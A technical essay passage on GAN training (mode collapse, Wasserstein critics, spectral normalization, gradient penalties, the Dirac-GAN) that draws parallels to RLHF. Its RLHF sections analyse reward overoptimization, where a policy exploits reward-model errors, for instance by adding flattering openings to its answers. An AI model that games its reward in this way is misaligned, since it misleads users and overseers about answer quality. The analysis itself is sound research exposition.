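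| Samples judged together | Generator A (two digits missing) | Generator B (all ten, unevenly) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 62% |
| 5 | 84% | 67% |

With single samples, the two generators are equally easy to detect. With packs of five, A is much easier to detect, because 67% of real packs contain at least one of the digits that A never makes, and any such pack must be real. So packing penalizes a generator more for leaving out a mode than for producing modes in uneven proportions.

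Packing still can't guarantee full variety, because a discriminator has a limited number of weights. Suppose a generator memorized a very large random sample of real images and produced nothing else. Any discriminator of modest size would give almost the same average score to that sample as to the whole distribution, so the objective would be close to its best value despite the generator's limited variety. Counting duplicates gives a rough check on variety. A batch of 400 images drawn uniformly at random from 115,000 has about an even chance of containing a repeat, so a generator whose batches of 400 usually contain near-duplicates can probably produce fewer than 115,000 distinct images.

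Some later GANs change the loss instead. A relativistic loss, which compares each generated image with a real one, also helps the generator cover more modes.

### Why RLHF loses variety without cycling

With a frozen reward model, only the first half of the GAN cycle can occur. The policy moves towards the highest-scoring answers, and their scores never fall in response. Variety can therefore decline steadily during training, and nothing pushes the policy to another mode.

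The KL penalty limits this loss of diversity, because the best policy only reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r/β). Take two answers that the reference model produces equally often, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the odds between them become e^(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7 to 1, so when the policy gives one of the two, it still gives the second 27% of the time. At β = 0.02, the odds are e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148 to 1, so it gives the first answer more than 99% of the time, even though people would prefer that answer only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula.

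Without the penalty, the best policy would collapse as a GAN generator does against a fixed discriminator. The penalty preserves variety among answers with equal rewards by keeping them in their original proportions. But reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same reward. Suppose people would be equally happy with any of a great many answers to a prompt, and the reward model's errors on those answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. After optimization at β = 0.1, these errors alone make two independent samples about 2.7 times as likely to be the same answer as before, and at β = 0.05, about 55 times as likely.

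A consistent bias can do more damage than noise. If people slightly prefer familiar wording, the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that are already likely under the reference model. Suppose the reward includes an extra term equal to 0.05 times the log of an answer's reference probability, and β = 0.05. Apart from the effect of the rest of the reward, the best policy then squares the reference probabilities, so an answer that was ten times as common as another becomes a hundred times as common.

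The formula describes where training would end, but a real run may lose variety in other ways before then. The policy learns only from the answers it samples, so once a good but unusual answer has become very rare, training can seldom reinforce it.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, describes the effects in the essay *Generative AI mode collapse*. Models trained on preferences start to sound alike, have trouble producing random numbers, and tend to rhyme even when asked for a poem that doesn't. They also become worse at simulating a varied population, which matters to social scientists who want to use them in place of survey respondents. Gwern says developers tolerate the loss of variety because the typical answer is often much better and the loss shows only across a large collection of outputs. A reward model also misses the loss, because it scores one answer at a time.

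These are a user's observations, not measurements, and they don't isolate the effect of the reward model. The essay attributes the loss of diversity to instruction tuning as well as RLHF, and notes that models without RLHF can pick up the same habits from ChatGPT's output, which is widespread online. Measuring how much reward optimization contributes would require sampling many answers to the same prompts just before and just after that stage of training.

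Gwern also says that the loss of variety makes the temperature setting useless. Temperature divides the logarithms of the odds between possible next tokens, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. If training has raised the odds between two sensible tokens to 148 to 1, a temperature of 2 lowers them to about 12 to 1. A temperature of 5 restores them to 2.7 to 1, but it also turns odds of a million to 1 against a nonsensical token into about 16 to 1. Raising the temperature can't bring back only the tokens that RLHF suppressed, because it makes all unlikely tokens more common.

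A better remedy, based on the critics that look at several samples, is to score a set of answers together. The difficulty is again the labels. A GAN's discriminator can compare a generated batch with a real one, but a reward model would need people to compare whole sets of answers, or some rule for how much variety each prompt deserves, since a request for a short story should get many different answers and a request for the capital of France only one. The reward could also include a discriminator trained on real examples, which researchers have since used to keep a policy's output varied in musical accompaniment.

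### The 2022 exchange about GANs as a warning

In 2022, a discussion on LessWrong connected mode collapse with overoptimization. Barak and Edelman had argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing “3-dimensional chess”* that people working with AI systems that have short-term goals could compete with AI systems that make long-term plans. In the comments, Barak described a company in which some AI systems write code and others test it, each with its own objective. He said that systems trained jointly, as in a GAN, could collapse into an undesirable equilibrium, but that this was "well understood". Edelman's replies in the thread concern other parts of the essay.

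Paul Christiano, who had worked on the early version of RLHF, disagreed. He expected the dynamics in Barak's company to be very different from those in a GAN. He thought they would depend on how people divided up the work and how well they could judge one AI system's output with the help of another. He wrote that mode collapse was not that well understood even in GANs, and that he would still want a lot more research on it if a single collapse would kill everyone. Barak replied that he had meant only that people knew about the problem, not that they knew how to solve it.

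Gwern then objected to both positions. Before calling the problem understood or unsolved, Gwern wanted evidence that scaling up BigGAN, a large image GAN from 2018, did not solve it. Gwern also wanted evidence against an explanation by Andrew Brock, BigGAN's lead author, that generators drop modes because their training batches contain too little variety.

Simple arithmetic makes Brock's explanation plausible. A random batch of 256 photographs from 1,000 equally common classes contains about 226 classes on average, and a batch of 2,048 contains about 871. A discriminator trained on the larger batch gets a much better sample of what the generator is missing. But this doesn't show that larger batches are enough, and they wouldn't remove the generator's incentive to concentrate on the top-scoring image.

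Gwern makes the fuller case for scale in *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*. BigGAN trained on JFT-300M, a dataset about 300 times the size of ImageNet, without diverging or needing special tuning. An informal group that included Gwern later trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on a mixture of about 110 million images, and those runs were also stable. These results are good evidence against the common belief that GANs become hopelessly unstable on large, varied datasets. They are much weaker evidence about mode collapse, since a generator can train smoothly while leaving out part of the data. StyleGAN2's output on the mixture looked mostly like suggestive blobs, and a software bug held back BigGAN's. Gwern also considers it an advantage that GANs produce good samples from most of the distribution rather than worse samples from nearly all of it, which means accepting some missing modes.

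Varied data seemed to make it harder for GANs to produce convincing images. *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* observed that the best GAN for CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, made much more convincing images than the best GAN for ImageNet. That comparison concerns image quality, not coverage, so it doesn't refute Gwern either. Neither side of the thread cited a count of missing modes at different scales, which they needed to settle their disagreement.

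Barak next pointed to a different failure, overoptimization, in work connected with InstructGPT, where a language model was trained against a model of human scores. He argued that, in general, the input that maximizes a learned approximation may do poorly on the true measure, because maximizing pushes towards the extremes where the two differ.

A researcher who co-wrote the overoptimization study that Barak seemed to have in mind then joined the thread. According to Nathan Lambert's lectures on RLHF, the study used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and trained the policy against the smaller ones. The researcher pointed out that the study's reward models had trained only on samples from the original policy, while a GAN's discriminator keeps training on new ones. Repeatedly retraining the reward models should therefore reduce overoptimization.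 The researcher also wrote that mode collapse in GANs seemed "largely unrelated" to overoptimization, and that Gwern's point had mostly been about mode collapse.

Mode collapse in GANs is a different failure from overoptimization. In the example with cats and dogs, the generator collapses even though the discriminator makes no errors and the pictures are perfect. Overoptimization requires a critic whose highest scores are wrong, and it can occur with no loss of variety, for instance if a policy adds the same flattering opening to a thousand otherwise different answers. Refitting the critic should reduce overoptimization by correcting those errors, but in a GAN, refitting drives the generator from one mode to the next.

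Barak's example therefore did not support his warning about joint training. The reward model in the study stayed fixed while the policy trained against it, so the two could not have drifted together into a bad equilibrium. His argument about maximizing an approximation is sound, but it applies most directly to a fixed critic.

In RLHF, though, loss of variety and overoptimization are more closely related than the co-author's remark might suggest. The factor exp(r/β) drives both. It concentrates the policy on the few answers that score highest, even when they do so because of the reward model's errors. Raising β limits both problems. A more accurate reward model reduces overoptimization, but it removes only the loss of variety that errors cause. If the answer with a reward of 1.0 really is slightly better than the one with 0.9, the best policy at β = 0.02 will still choose the better answer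 more than 99% of the time.

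## Wasserstein GANs and spectral normalization: limiting how steep the critic can be

A discriminator can also be too accurate to train a generator. If it gives every real image a 1 and every generated image a 0, a slightly better generated image still gets a 0, so the generator gets no signal about how to improve. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that such a discriminator exists under conditions that image GANs usually meet. Researchers responded with several methods that limit how steeply a critic's score can change as the image changes.

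### The perfect discriminator

The proof relies on how few dimensions the images occupy. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 by 64 pixel colour image can vary its output in at most 100 independent directions, although the image consists of 12,288 numbers. Its images therefore lie on a thin surface inside the space of all possible images. Real photographs seem to lie on a thin surface too, since almost every random setting of the pixels looks like static. Two such surfaces hardly ever overlap, just as two curves drawn at random through a room hardly ever touch. A discriminator can then output exactly 1 around the real images and exactly 0 around the generated ones, so its gradient is zero in both places.

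To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's accuracy went to 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generated images looked good. Under the original GAN loss, the gradient reaching the generator shrank as the discriminator better approximated the density ratio. In what they call the best case, the gradient fell by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator steps.

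The non-saturating loss, −log D, doesn't solve the problem. Its gradient is the discriminator's gradient divided by D, so any noise is magnified when D is nearly zero. In the same experiment, the gradients grew and became more erratic, and following them made the images worse.

Arjovsky and Bottou also worked out what −log D does when the two distributions overlap and the discriminator is optimal. The generator then follows the gradient of

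KL(p_gen ‖ p_data) − 2 · JS(p_gen, p_data),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The first term heavily penalizes images that the real data would almost never contain, but hardly penalizes leaving out a whole kind of image. The second has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart. This is a possible reason for mode collapse besides the cycling between cats and dogs, though it assumes an overlap that the perfect-discriminator theorems rule out.

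Arjovsky and Bottou's first remedy was to add random noise to both sets of images, which thickens the two surfaces until they overlap. The generator has to train through noisy images too. Otherwise it optimizes on its own thin surface of noise-free images, where training does little to make the discriminator accurate. They warned that the discriminator would then be extremely vulnerable to adversarial examples.

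### From parallel lines to the Wasserstein critic

*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) proposed a different measure of the mismatch and explained its advantage with an example of two parallel lines. The real points are (0, Z) and the generated points are (θ, Z), where Z is a random number between 0 and 1 and θ is the generator's only weight. The two distributions are therefore vertical segments |θ| apart.

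The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two. On the real segment, the real data has twice the density of the mixture, so the log of the ratio is log 2 at every point. The same holds for the generated data on its segment, so the average is log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence has this value whether the gap between the segments is 5 or 0.0001, and falls to zero only when they coincide. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever there is a gap, and a generator that followed it would not move.

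The Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the least average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

W(p_data, p_gen) = min E[‖x − y‖],

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing real points x with generated points y. In the example every point has to cross the gap and none has to go further, so W = |θ|. Its slope is 1 in size however wide the gap is, and following it downhill brings the segments together.

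Searching all possible pairings of images is hopeless, so Arjovsky and colleagues used an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich-Rubinstein dual:

W(p_data, p_gen) = max over f of E_data[f(x)] − E_gen[f(x)].

Here f can be any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which means that its values at two inputs differ by no more than the distance between them. For any pairing of real and generated points, the difference between the two averages of f is the average of f(x) − f(y) over the pairs. Each of those terms is at most ‖x − y‖, so the difference can't exceed the average distance between paired points, even for the pairing that makes this distance smallest. The theorem supplies the harder half of the equivalence, that for some f the difference equals that smallest average distance.

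For the two segments with θ positive, one such f is minus the first coordinate. It is 0 on real points and −θ on generated points, a difference of θ. Without the Lipschitz limit, we could multiply f by 1,000 to get a difference of 1,000θ, or by any larger number, so the maximum would be infinite. A limit of K instead of 1 multiplies the maximum by K, so the exact limit matters little as long as there is one.

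In a Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, a neural network serves as f. It trains to widen the gap between its average scores for real and generated images, while the generator trains to raise the scores of its own images. The WGAN papers call the network a critic because it outputs an unrestricted number instead of a probability. On two well-separated Gaussians, Arjovsky and colleagues found that an ordinary discriminator saturated, while the WGAN critic's output was nearly linear from one to the other.

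"Wasserstein GAN" concluded that the critic can and should be trained to its optimum before each generator step, and that doing so makes mode collapse impossible. The second claim is too strong. In the example with cats and dogs, suppose the two images are a distance of 10 apart. If the generator makes only cats, the optimal WGAN critic scores dogs 10 points above cats. The generator's best response is to switch entirely to dogs, so the cycle from the ordinary GAN returns unless the generator takes small steps.

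### Weight clipping and the gradient penalty

The theory doesn't specify how to keep a neural network's Lipschitz constant within a limit. Arjovsky and colleagues clipped the weights after every update, moving any weight outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01 to the nearer end. Limiting the weights also limits the critic's slope, although nobody knows the value of that limit for a given network. They call clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide range slows the critic's training because the weights take a long time to reach the limit, while a narrow range can make the gradients vanish when the network has many layers.

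In *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) trained a 12-layer critic with weights clipped at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Each time, the gradient grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. Doubling or halving the gradient at each of 12 layers changes it by a factor of 4,096. Clipping also pushed most weights to the two ends of the permitted range, and the resulting critics captured only crude features of simple test distributions.

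Their replacement, known as WGAN-GP, penalizes the slope directly. It rests on a property of the optimal critic. If the cheapest pairing matches real point x with generated point y, the optimal f differs between them by exactly ‖x − y‖. Since f can't change faster than the distance, it has to change at the full rate all the way along the straight line between them, so its gradient there has length 1. The program therefore draws a real image x, a generated image y and a random number ε between 0 and 1, forms the blend x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)y, and adds this to the critic's loss:

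λ · (‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)².

With λ = 10, the value they used throughout, a gradient of length 3 costs 40 and a gradient of length 0.5 costs 2.5. The penalty punishes slopes that are too gentle as well as too steep. (Later penalties push the slope towards zero instead, which turns out to matter for convergence.)

This penalty only loosely matches the theory. The property holds when the optimal pairing matches x with y, but the program draws them independently. The program also checks the slope only at the sampled blends, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the dual formula needs a limit that holds over the entire space.

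WGAN-GP made training much more reliable. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 random network designs and trained each on small ImageNet pictures with both the standard GAN loss and WGAN-GP. With WGAN-GP, 189 designs reached an Inception Score above 5, compared with 42 for the standard loss. Above 7, the counts were 109 and 6. Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledged choosing the range of designs to show where the method works. On photographs of bedrooms, only WGAN-GP trained every design they tried with the same settings, including a 101-layer network. For equivalent designs, image quality was about the same as with the standard loss. The benefit came from being able to train larger networks, one of which set a record Inception Score of 7.86 on CIFAR-10 without using labels.

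They also trained a small text generator. Unlike policies in RLHF, it passed the critic probabilities for the character at each position instead of sampling. Real text has one definite character at each position, so an ordinary discriminator can reject all the generator's output just by detecting probabilities that aren't exactly 0 or 1, which has nothing to do with language. A critic with a limited slope has to score output higher as it gets closer to definite characters, so the generator still gets a useful gradient. The samples were 32-character strings full of spelling errors, but Gulrajani and colleagues could not get comparable ones with the standard loss.

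### Spectral normalization

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, objected that the gradient penalty depends on the generator's current images, so the points where it acts shift as the generator changes. They instead limited the critic's slope by constraining its weights, so the limit applies to every possible input.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. The largest singular value of W, written σ(W), is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. Spectral normalization divides W by σ(W), so that no vector gets longer. The common activation functions between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, don't increase distances either. A small change to the image can therefore grow by at most σ(W₁) in the first layer, by σ(W₂) in the second, and so on, which gives

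Lipschitz constant of f ≤ σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(W_L).

Ten layers with singular values of up to 1.5 could magnify a change 58 times. After normalization every factor is 1, and so is the bound. (For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues normalized a rearranged matrix of the filter weights, whose σ can differ from the layer's true stretch by a fixed factor.)

The bound can be very loose. Suppose one layer keeps the first coordinate and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a largest singular value of 1, but together they shrink every input to a tenth of its length. A spectrally normalized discriminator may therefore be much flatter than the limit allows.

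Calculating σ(W) exactly at each step would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns the vector toward the direction that W stretches most. For example, if W triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, then, ignoring the rescaling, the vector (1, 1) becomes (9, 1), then (81, 1), and soon points almost entirely along the first axis, which W stretches by σ(W) = 3. The weights change little between updates, so one round per update is enough if it starts from the previous update's vector.

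Miyato and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with one convolutional network design, taking each method's best result across six optimizer settings. Real photographs had an Inception Score of 11.24 and an FID of 7.8.

| Limit on the discriminator | Loss | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | Standard GAN | 6.41 | 42.6 |
| Gradient penalty | Wasserstein | 6.68 | 40.2 |
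| Gradient penalty | Standard GAN | 6.93 | 37.7 |
| Orthonormal regularization | Standard GAN | 7.40 | 29.0 |
| Spectral normalization | Standard GAN | 7.42 | 29.3 |
| Spectral normalization | Hinge | 7.58 | 25.5 |

The hinge loss stops rewarding the discriminator for raising a real image's score above 1 or lowering a generated image's below −1. Orthonormal regularization pushes all of each weight matrix's singular values towards 1, not just the largest. On STL-10, a more varied dataset, it beat spectral normalization after the same amount of training, with an FID of 46.7 against 53.1. On the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a GAN without normalization collapsed at the start of training. Orthonormal regularization stopped improving after about 20,000 steps, while spectral normalization kept improving and produced what Miyato and colleagues believed were the first decent ImageNet pictures from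 a single generator and discriminator.

WGAN-GP also failed in their tests at high learning rates, where spectral normalization still worked. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim by Gulrajani and colleagues that WGAN-GP needs almost no tuning, because Gulrajani's group changed the networks and held the optimizer fixed, while these tests mostly did the reverse. *On the estimation of the Wasserstein distance in generative models* (Pinetz, Soukup and Pock, 2019) also describes WGANs as heavily dependent on their settings.

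### Does the Wasserstein distance explain the results?

The table already gives a reason for doubt, because the gradient penalty did slightly better with the standard GAN loss than with the Wasserstein loss it was invented for, and the best results came from methods that aren't designed to estimate a Wasserstein distance.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, tested how accurately a critic estimates the Wasserstein distance. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and used a standard optimization method to calculate the true distance between them, 41.21. Then they trained a WGAN-GP critic on the two sets for 300,000 steps. After they corrected for the critic's actual slope, its estimate was about ten times too small. Estimating the distance is harder in ordinary training, where the critic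 typically gets ten steps or fewer before the generator changes.

Estimating the Wasserstein distance more accurately made the images worse. Another version of the WGAN, which uses a different form of the dual, estimated the distance between batches of real and generated faces very accurately, but its faces were blurry. WGAN-GP made realistic faces even though it estimated the distance poorly.

Part of the explanation is that training compares small batches. Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch consisting entirely of copies of the average face was closer to a batch of real faces than a second batch of real faces was. A generator that reproduced the data perfectly would therefore score worse than one that always produced the same blurry average face. Something similar happens with any high-dimensional Gaussian, where two random points are typically about 1.4 times as far from each other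 as either is from the centre. Larger batches would not solve the problem, because even for a simple Gaussian in 20 dimensions, Stanczuk and colleagues extrapolated that reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than 10²⁰ samples.

They think the deeper problem is that the method compares individual images pixel by pixel. By that measure, two photographs of the same person in different light can be further apart than photographs of unrelated things. The images stayed blurry even when they switched to a variant of the Wasserstein distance that needs far fewer samples, which supports this explanation.

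The experiments in "Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)" make a strong case that WGAN-GP doesn't work by minimizing the Wasserstein distance. The title's claim that it works because of this failure has weaker support, because the accurate estimators also replaced or removed the critic's usual training. A Wasserstein distance based on perceptual features instead of pixels might also have done well, but the paper leaves that for future work.

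That leaves the limit on steepness. In a small test on eight clusters of points, Stanczuk and colleagues found that a discriminator with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant of 1 improved both an ordinary GAN and a WGAN. They also cite a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues, in which no GAN loss consistently beat the others once each had enough tuning. *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision* (Wang, She and Ward, 2019) describes another benchmark study, which recommended the original loss with spectral normalization as a starting point for new datasets. Wang, She and Ward add that the study's datasets weren't varied enough to test diversity.

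Spectral normalization has its own weakness, because it controls only the largest singular value of each weight matrix. In *Spectral Regularization for Combating Mode Collapse in GANs*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2019) trained spectrally normalized GANs in 26 settings and reported mode collapse in 10. In all 10, most of the discriminator's other singular values fell sharply while normalization held the largest at 1. In the other 16, the pattern of singular values stayed roughly the same. In one run, image quality was good up to step 19,000, began to slip at 20,000 and was much worse by 21,000, and the singular values fell at the same time.

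A layer with one singular value of 1 and the rest near 0 passes on a single feature of its input and discards the others. If the difference between cats and dogs lies among the discarded features, the discriminator can't penalize a generator that has stopped making dogs. Liu and colleagues kept the smaller singular values from falling by raising them during training, and they report that this always prevented mode collapse too. They take this as proof that the fall in singular values causes mode collapse. Their intervention is better evidence than seeing the two happen together, but it also makes the discriminator more sensitive in many directions at once, which could help for other reasons. They identified mode collapse partly by a rapid worsening of the Inception Score and FID, which can also happen when training breaks down in some other way.

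In their experiments, larger batches did not always prevent mode collapse. On CIFAR-10 with a fairly narrow discriminator, training went normally with batches of 8, 16 and 32 but collapsed with batches of 64, 128 and 256. With discriminators at least twice as wide, training never collapsed on that dataset, even with batches of 1,024. BigGAN, which combines spectral normalization with very large batches, also becomes unstable.

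### A gentle slope can still lead the wrong way

A Lipschitz limit stops a critic from giving nearly identical images very different scores. With a limit of 1, two images that are 0.1 apart can differ in score by at most 0.1, so defects too small to see have little effect and the critic has to rely on larger differences. This helps keep its gradient useful for training the generator.

The limit gives less protection against exploitation than it sounds, because small changes to many pixels add up to a long distance. The linear classifier with 154,587 inputs and weights of size 0.001 has a gradient of length 0.001 × √154,587, or about 0.39, well within a Lipschitz limit of 1. Nudging every input by 0.05 still fooled it, because the combined change has length 19.7.

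A limit on steepness also doesn't make the score right. If one divided the score of the classifier that associated horses with blue sky by a large enough number, it would satisfy any Lipschitz limit but still give blue sky a higher score. Similarly, dividing every reward by 100 makes a reward model 100 times less steep, but if the developer also divides β by 100, r/β is unchanged, so the best policy is the same and has the same errors.

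Retraining a critic can correct such errors, but its training data limit how well. Gulrajani and colleagues trained large WGANs on only 1,000 handwritten digits, using either weight clipping or a gradient penalty to limit the critic's slope. With both methods, the critic still memorized its training digits, and its loss on them diverged from its loss on digits it had not trained on.

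## The Dirac-GAN: why gradient penalties make training converge

A critic's slope also affects whether training converges. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) studied this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, using a GAN small enough to analyse by hand. They call it the Dirac-GAN, after the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

### A GAN with two weights

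In the Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number, θ. The discriminator's raw score for a number x is D(x) = ψx, a line with slope ψ. Each network therefore has one weight, and training succeeds if θ reaches 0 and stays there.

In Mescheder and colleagues' sign convention, a high score marks a point as generated, so the discriminator's training raises the score of θ and the generator's training lowers it. With the standard GAN loss, the objective is f(ψθ) plus a constant, where f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)). The slope of f is f'(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), which always lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1/2 at t = 0. If the learning rate is very small, the two weights change at these rates:

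rate of change of θ = −f'(ψθ) · ψ

rate of change of ψ = f'(ψθ) · θ

Suppose the generator starts at θ = 1 and the discriminator starts flat, with ψ = 0. The generated point lies to the right of the real one, so ψ grows, and the positive slope pushes the generator left towards 0. But ψ keeps growing as long as θ is positive, so the slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data. The generator overshoots, and ψ starts to fall once θ is negative. By the time the discriminator is flat again, the generator is at −1, and the same thing happens in the other direction.

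Multiplying the first rate by θ and the second by ψ gives two terms that sum to zero, so θ² + ψ² stays constant and the two weights move around a circle forever.

The eigenvalues of the system at the solution, θ = ψ = 0, describe the same behaviour. A small deviation from the solution changes like e^(λt), where λ is an eigenvalue and t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The real part of λ determines how fast the deviation grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Here the eigenvalues are ±f'(0)i, or ±0.5i. Their real part is zero, so the deviation rotates without shrinking.

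Real training takes steps of finite size, which can move the weights away from the solution. If both networks update at the same time with learning rate h, each step near the solution multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + h²/4). At h = 0.1, a thousand steps multiply a small deviation by about 3.5. Mescheder and colleagues found that the weights moved in stable cycles when the networks took turns. With the non-saturating loss, the weights do approach the solution in the limit of tiny steps, but the distance shrinks only like 1/√t, where t is training time, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as long.

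*Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017) had already proved that GAN training converges once it gets close enough to the solution, which seemed to rule this out. But its main result assumes that the real and generated data cover the same region near the solution. Two single points do so only when they coincide. Images probably don't either, since they seem to lie on thin surfaces. The GAN loss compares scores on those surfaces but doesn't flatten the score in directions that lead off them, so a generator that already matches the data can still be pushed away. To prevent this, the discriminator's slope should be zero at the real data once the generator matches them, as *Image Generation Models* (2026) also explains.

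### Adding a penalty on the slope

The simplest remedy is to charge the discriminator (γ/2)ψ² for having a slope. This adds −γψ to the rate of change of ψ, so the slope decays unless the generator's error keeps renewing it. The eigenvalues become

λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f'(0)²).

With f'(0) = 1/2, three values of γ give very different results. The last column shows how long the generator takes to close 99% of its gap to the data if it starts slightly away from the data and the discriminator starts flat.

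| Penalty strength γ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour near the solution | Time to close 99% of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | Circles | Never |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | Converges fast, without rotating | About 13 |
| 10 | −0.025 and −9.975 | Converges very slowly | About 184 |

Any positive γ makes the real parts of both eigenvalues negative, so training converges if the learning rate is small enough. Below γ = 1 the weights spiral inward, and at γ = 1 the rotation disappears. Above that, a stronger penalty slows training because it flattens the discriminator, which gives the generator a smaller gradient to learn from. At γ = 10, the discriminator's slope settles almost immediately at about θ/20. The generator's speed is half that slope, or about θ/40, so it covers only 2.5% of the remaining distance per unit of time.

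Adding random noise to the real and generated points has a similar effect. With noise of variance 2, both eigenvalues are again −0.5. Arjovsky and Bottou intended the noise to make the two distributions overlap, but it also flattens the discriminator as the generator approaches the data, and this flattening stops the circling.

WGAN-GP also penalizes the slope, but it pushes the slope's size towards 1 instead of 0. In the Dirac-GAN its penalty is (γ/2)(|ψ| − 1)², which is lowest at ψ = ±1. Even when the generator matches the data exactly, this penalty pushes the discriminator away from the flat line that would keep the generator there. Near the solution, each discriminator update has a size of roughly γ times the learning rate, so the updates don't shrink to zero as they would if training converged.

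This proof assumes a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice and leave explaining why to future research. It may work well because a generator that hovers close to the data already makes good images.

### Freezing the discriminator

Mescheder and colleagues never stop training the discriminator, but their equations make it easy to work out what would happen if they did. Suppose the generator has just reached the data while moving around the circle, so θ = 0 and the discriminator's weight ψ is 1, and we then hold ψ fixed.

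The generator already matches the data at θ = 0, but with the discriminator frozen, the rate of change of θ is −1/(1 + e^θ). This is never zero, so the generator moves left without stopping, starting at a speed of 0.5 and accelerating towards 1. Its loss improves the whole way. In the ordinary Dirac-GAN, the discriminator keeps training, so its slope would start to flatten as soon as the generator overshot and would eventually reverse.

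RLHF deals with this problem by adding a KL penalty. The KL divergence between two Gaussians of the same width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, so a quadratic cost is a reasonable stand-in for it in one dimension. Suppose the generator pays 0.25 · θ² for leaving its starting point, which pulls it back with a strength of 0.5 times its distance from 0. It now stops where the pull balances the push from the discriminator:

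0.5 · |θ| = 1/(1 + e^θ), which gives θ ≈ −1.69.

This answer is stable, in that the generator returns to it after a small disturbance, but it is wrong and worse than the starting point. A pull ten times as strong would hold the generator at about −0.11, while a pull of strength 0.01 would let it drift to −100.

The strong pull works well here only because the generator started in the right place. People use RLHF because the starting model isn't good enough, so a fairer version starts the generator at θ = 1 and pulls it back towards 1. With a strength of 0.5, the generator happens to stop at exactly 0, where the data are. With half that strength, it goes past the data and stops at about −2.76. The frozen discriminator has the same slope on both sides of the data, so the slope can't be used to tell whether the generator has gone too far. Choosing the right strength requires other evidence about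 where the data are. A KL penalty can likewise limit how far a policy moves, but it can't correct the direction in which a reward model's errors push it.

If the discriminator keeps learning without a slope penalty, the strength of the pull doesn't affect where training can end. The discriminator's weight changes whenever θ is not 0, so the two networks can stop changing only when the generator is on the data and the discriminator's slope balances the pull.

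### From one weight to a whole network

In a real network, the slope is different at every input, so a penalty has to specify where to measure it. Mescheder and colleagues proposed two versions:

R1 = (γ/2) · E_data[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2) · E_gen[‖∇D(x)‖²]

R1 penalizes the discriminator's slope at real images, and R2 penalizes it at generated ones. In the Dirac-GAN the two penalties are identical, because the discriminator is a straight line and has the same slope everywhere.

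Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rates are small. The proof also requires that the generator can reproduce the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from the data. Training from random weights starts far from a solution, so the theorem doesn't cover most of a real run. In experiments, however, they successfully used R1 to train GANs on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, whereas training without a penalty soon led to mode collapse.

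### R3GAN and the relativistic loss

Huang and colleagues used both penalties in a GAN they call R3GAN, together with a relativistic loss. Where the classic loss applies f to the score of each image separately, the relativistic loss applies it to a difference:

E[ f(D(generated) − D(real)) ].

"The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!" argues that the relativistic loss helps with mode collapse. Under the classic loss, the discriminator might separate all the real images from all the generated ones with a single boundary. The generator can then lower its loss by moving its images just past that boundary, wherever that is easiest. The relativistic loss in effect keeps a boundary near every real image. The paper cites a proof by Sun and colleagues that this loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out modes.

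Gradient descent may not find a good minimum even when there are no bad ones. In the Dirac-GAN, the real point always scores 0, so subtracting its score changes nothing, and the relativistic loss makes the weights circle as before. Huang and colleagues therefore added the penalties and proved that the relativistic loss with R1 or R2 also converges when the weights start near the equilibrium.

They tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits. This gives 1,000 equally common modes, from 000 to 999, and a digit classifier can count how many the generator produces. The KL divergence in the table measures how unevenly the generator spreads its output over the modes, where 0 is perfectly even.

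| Loss | Penalties | Modes produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
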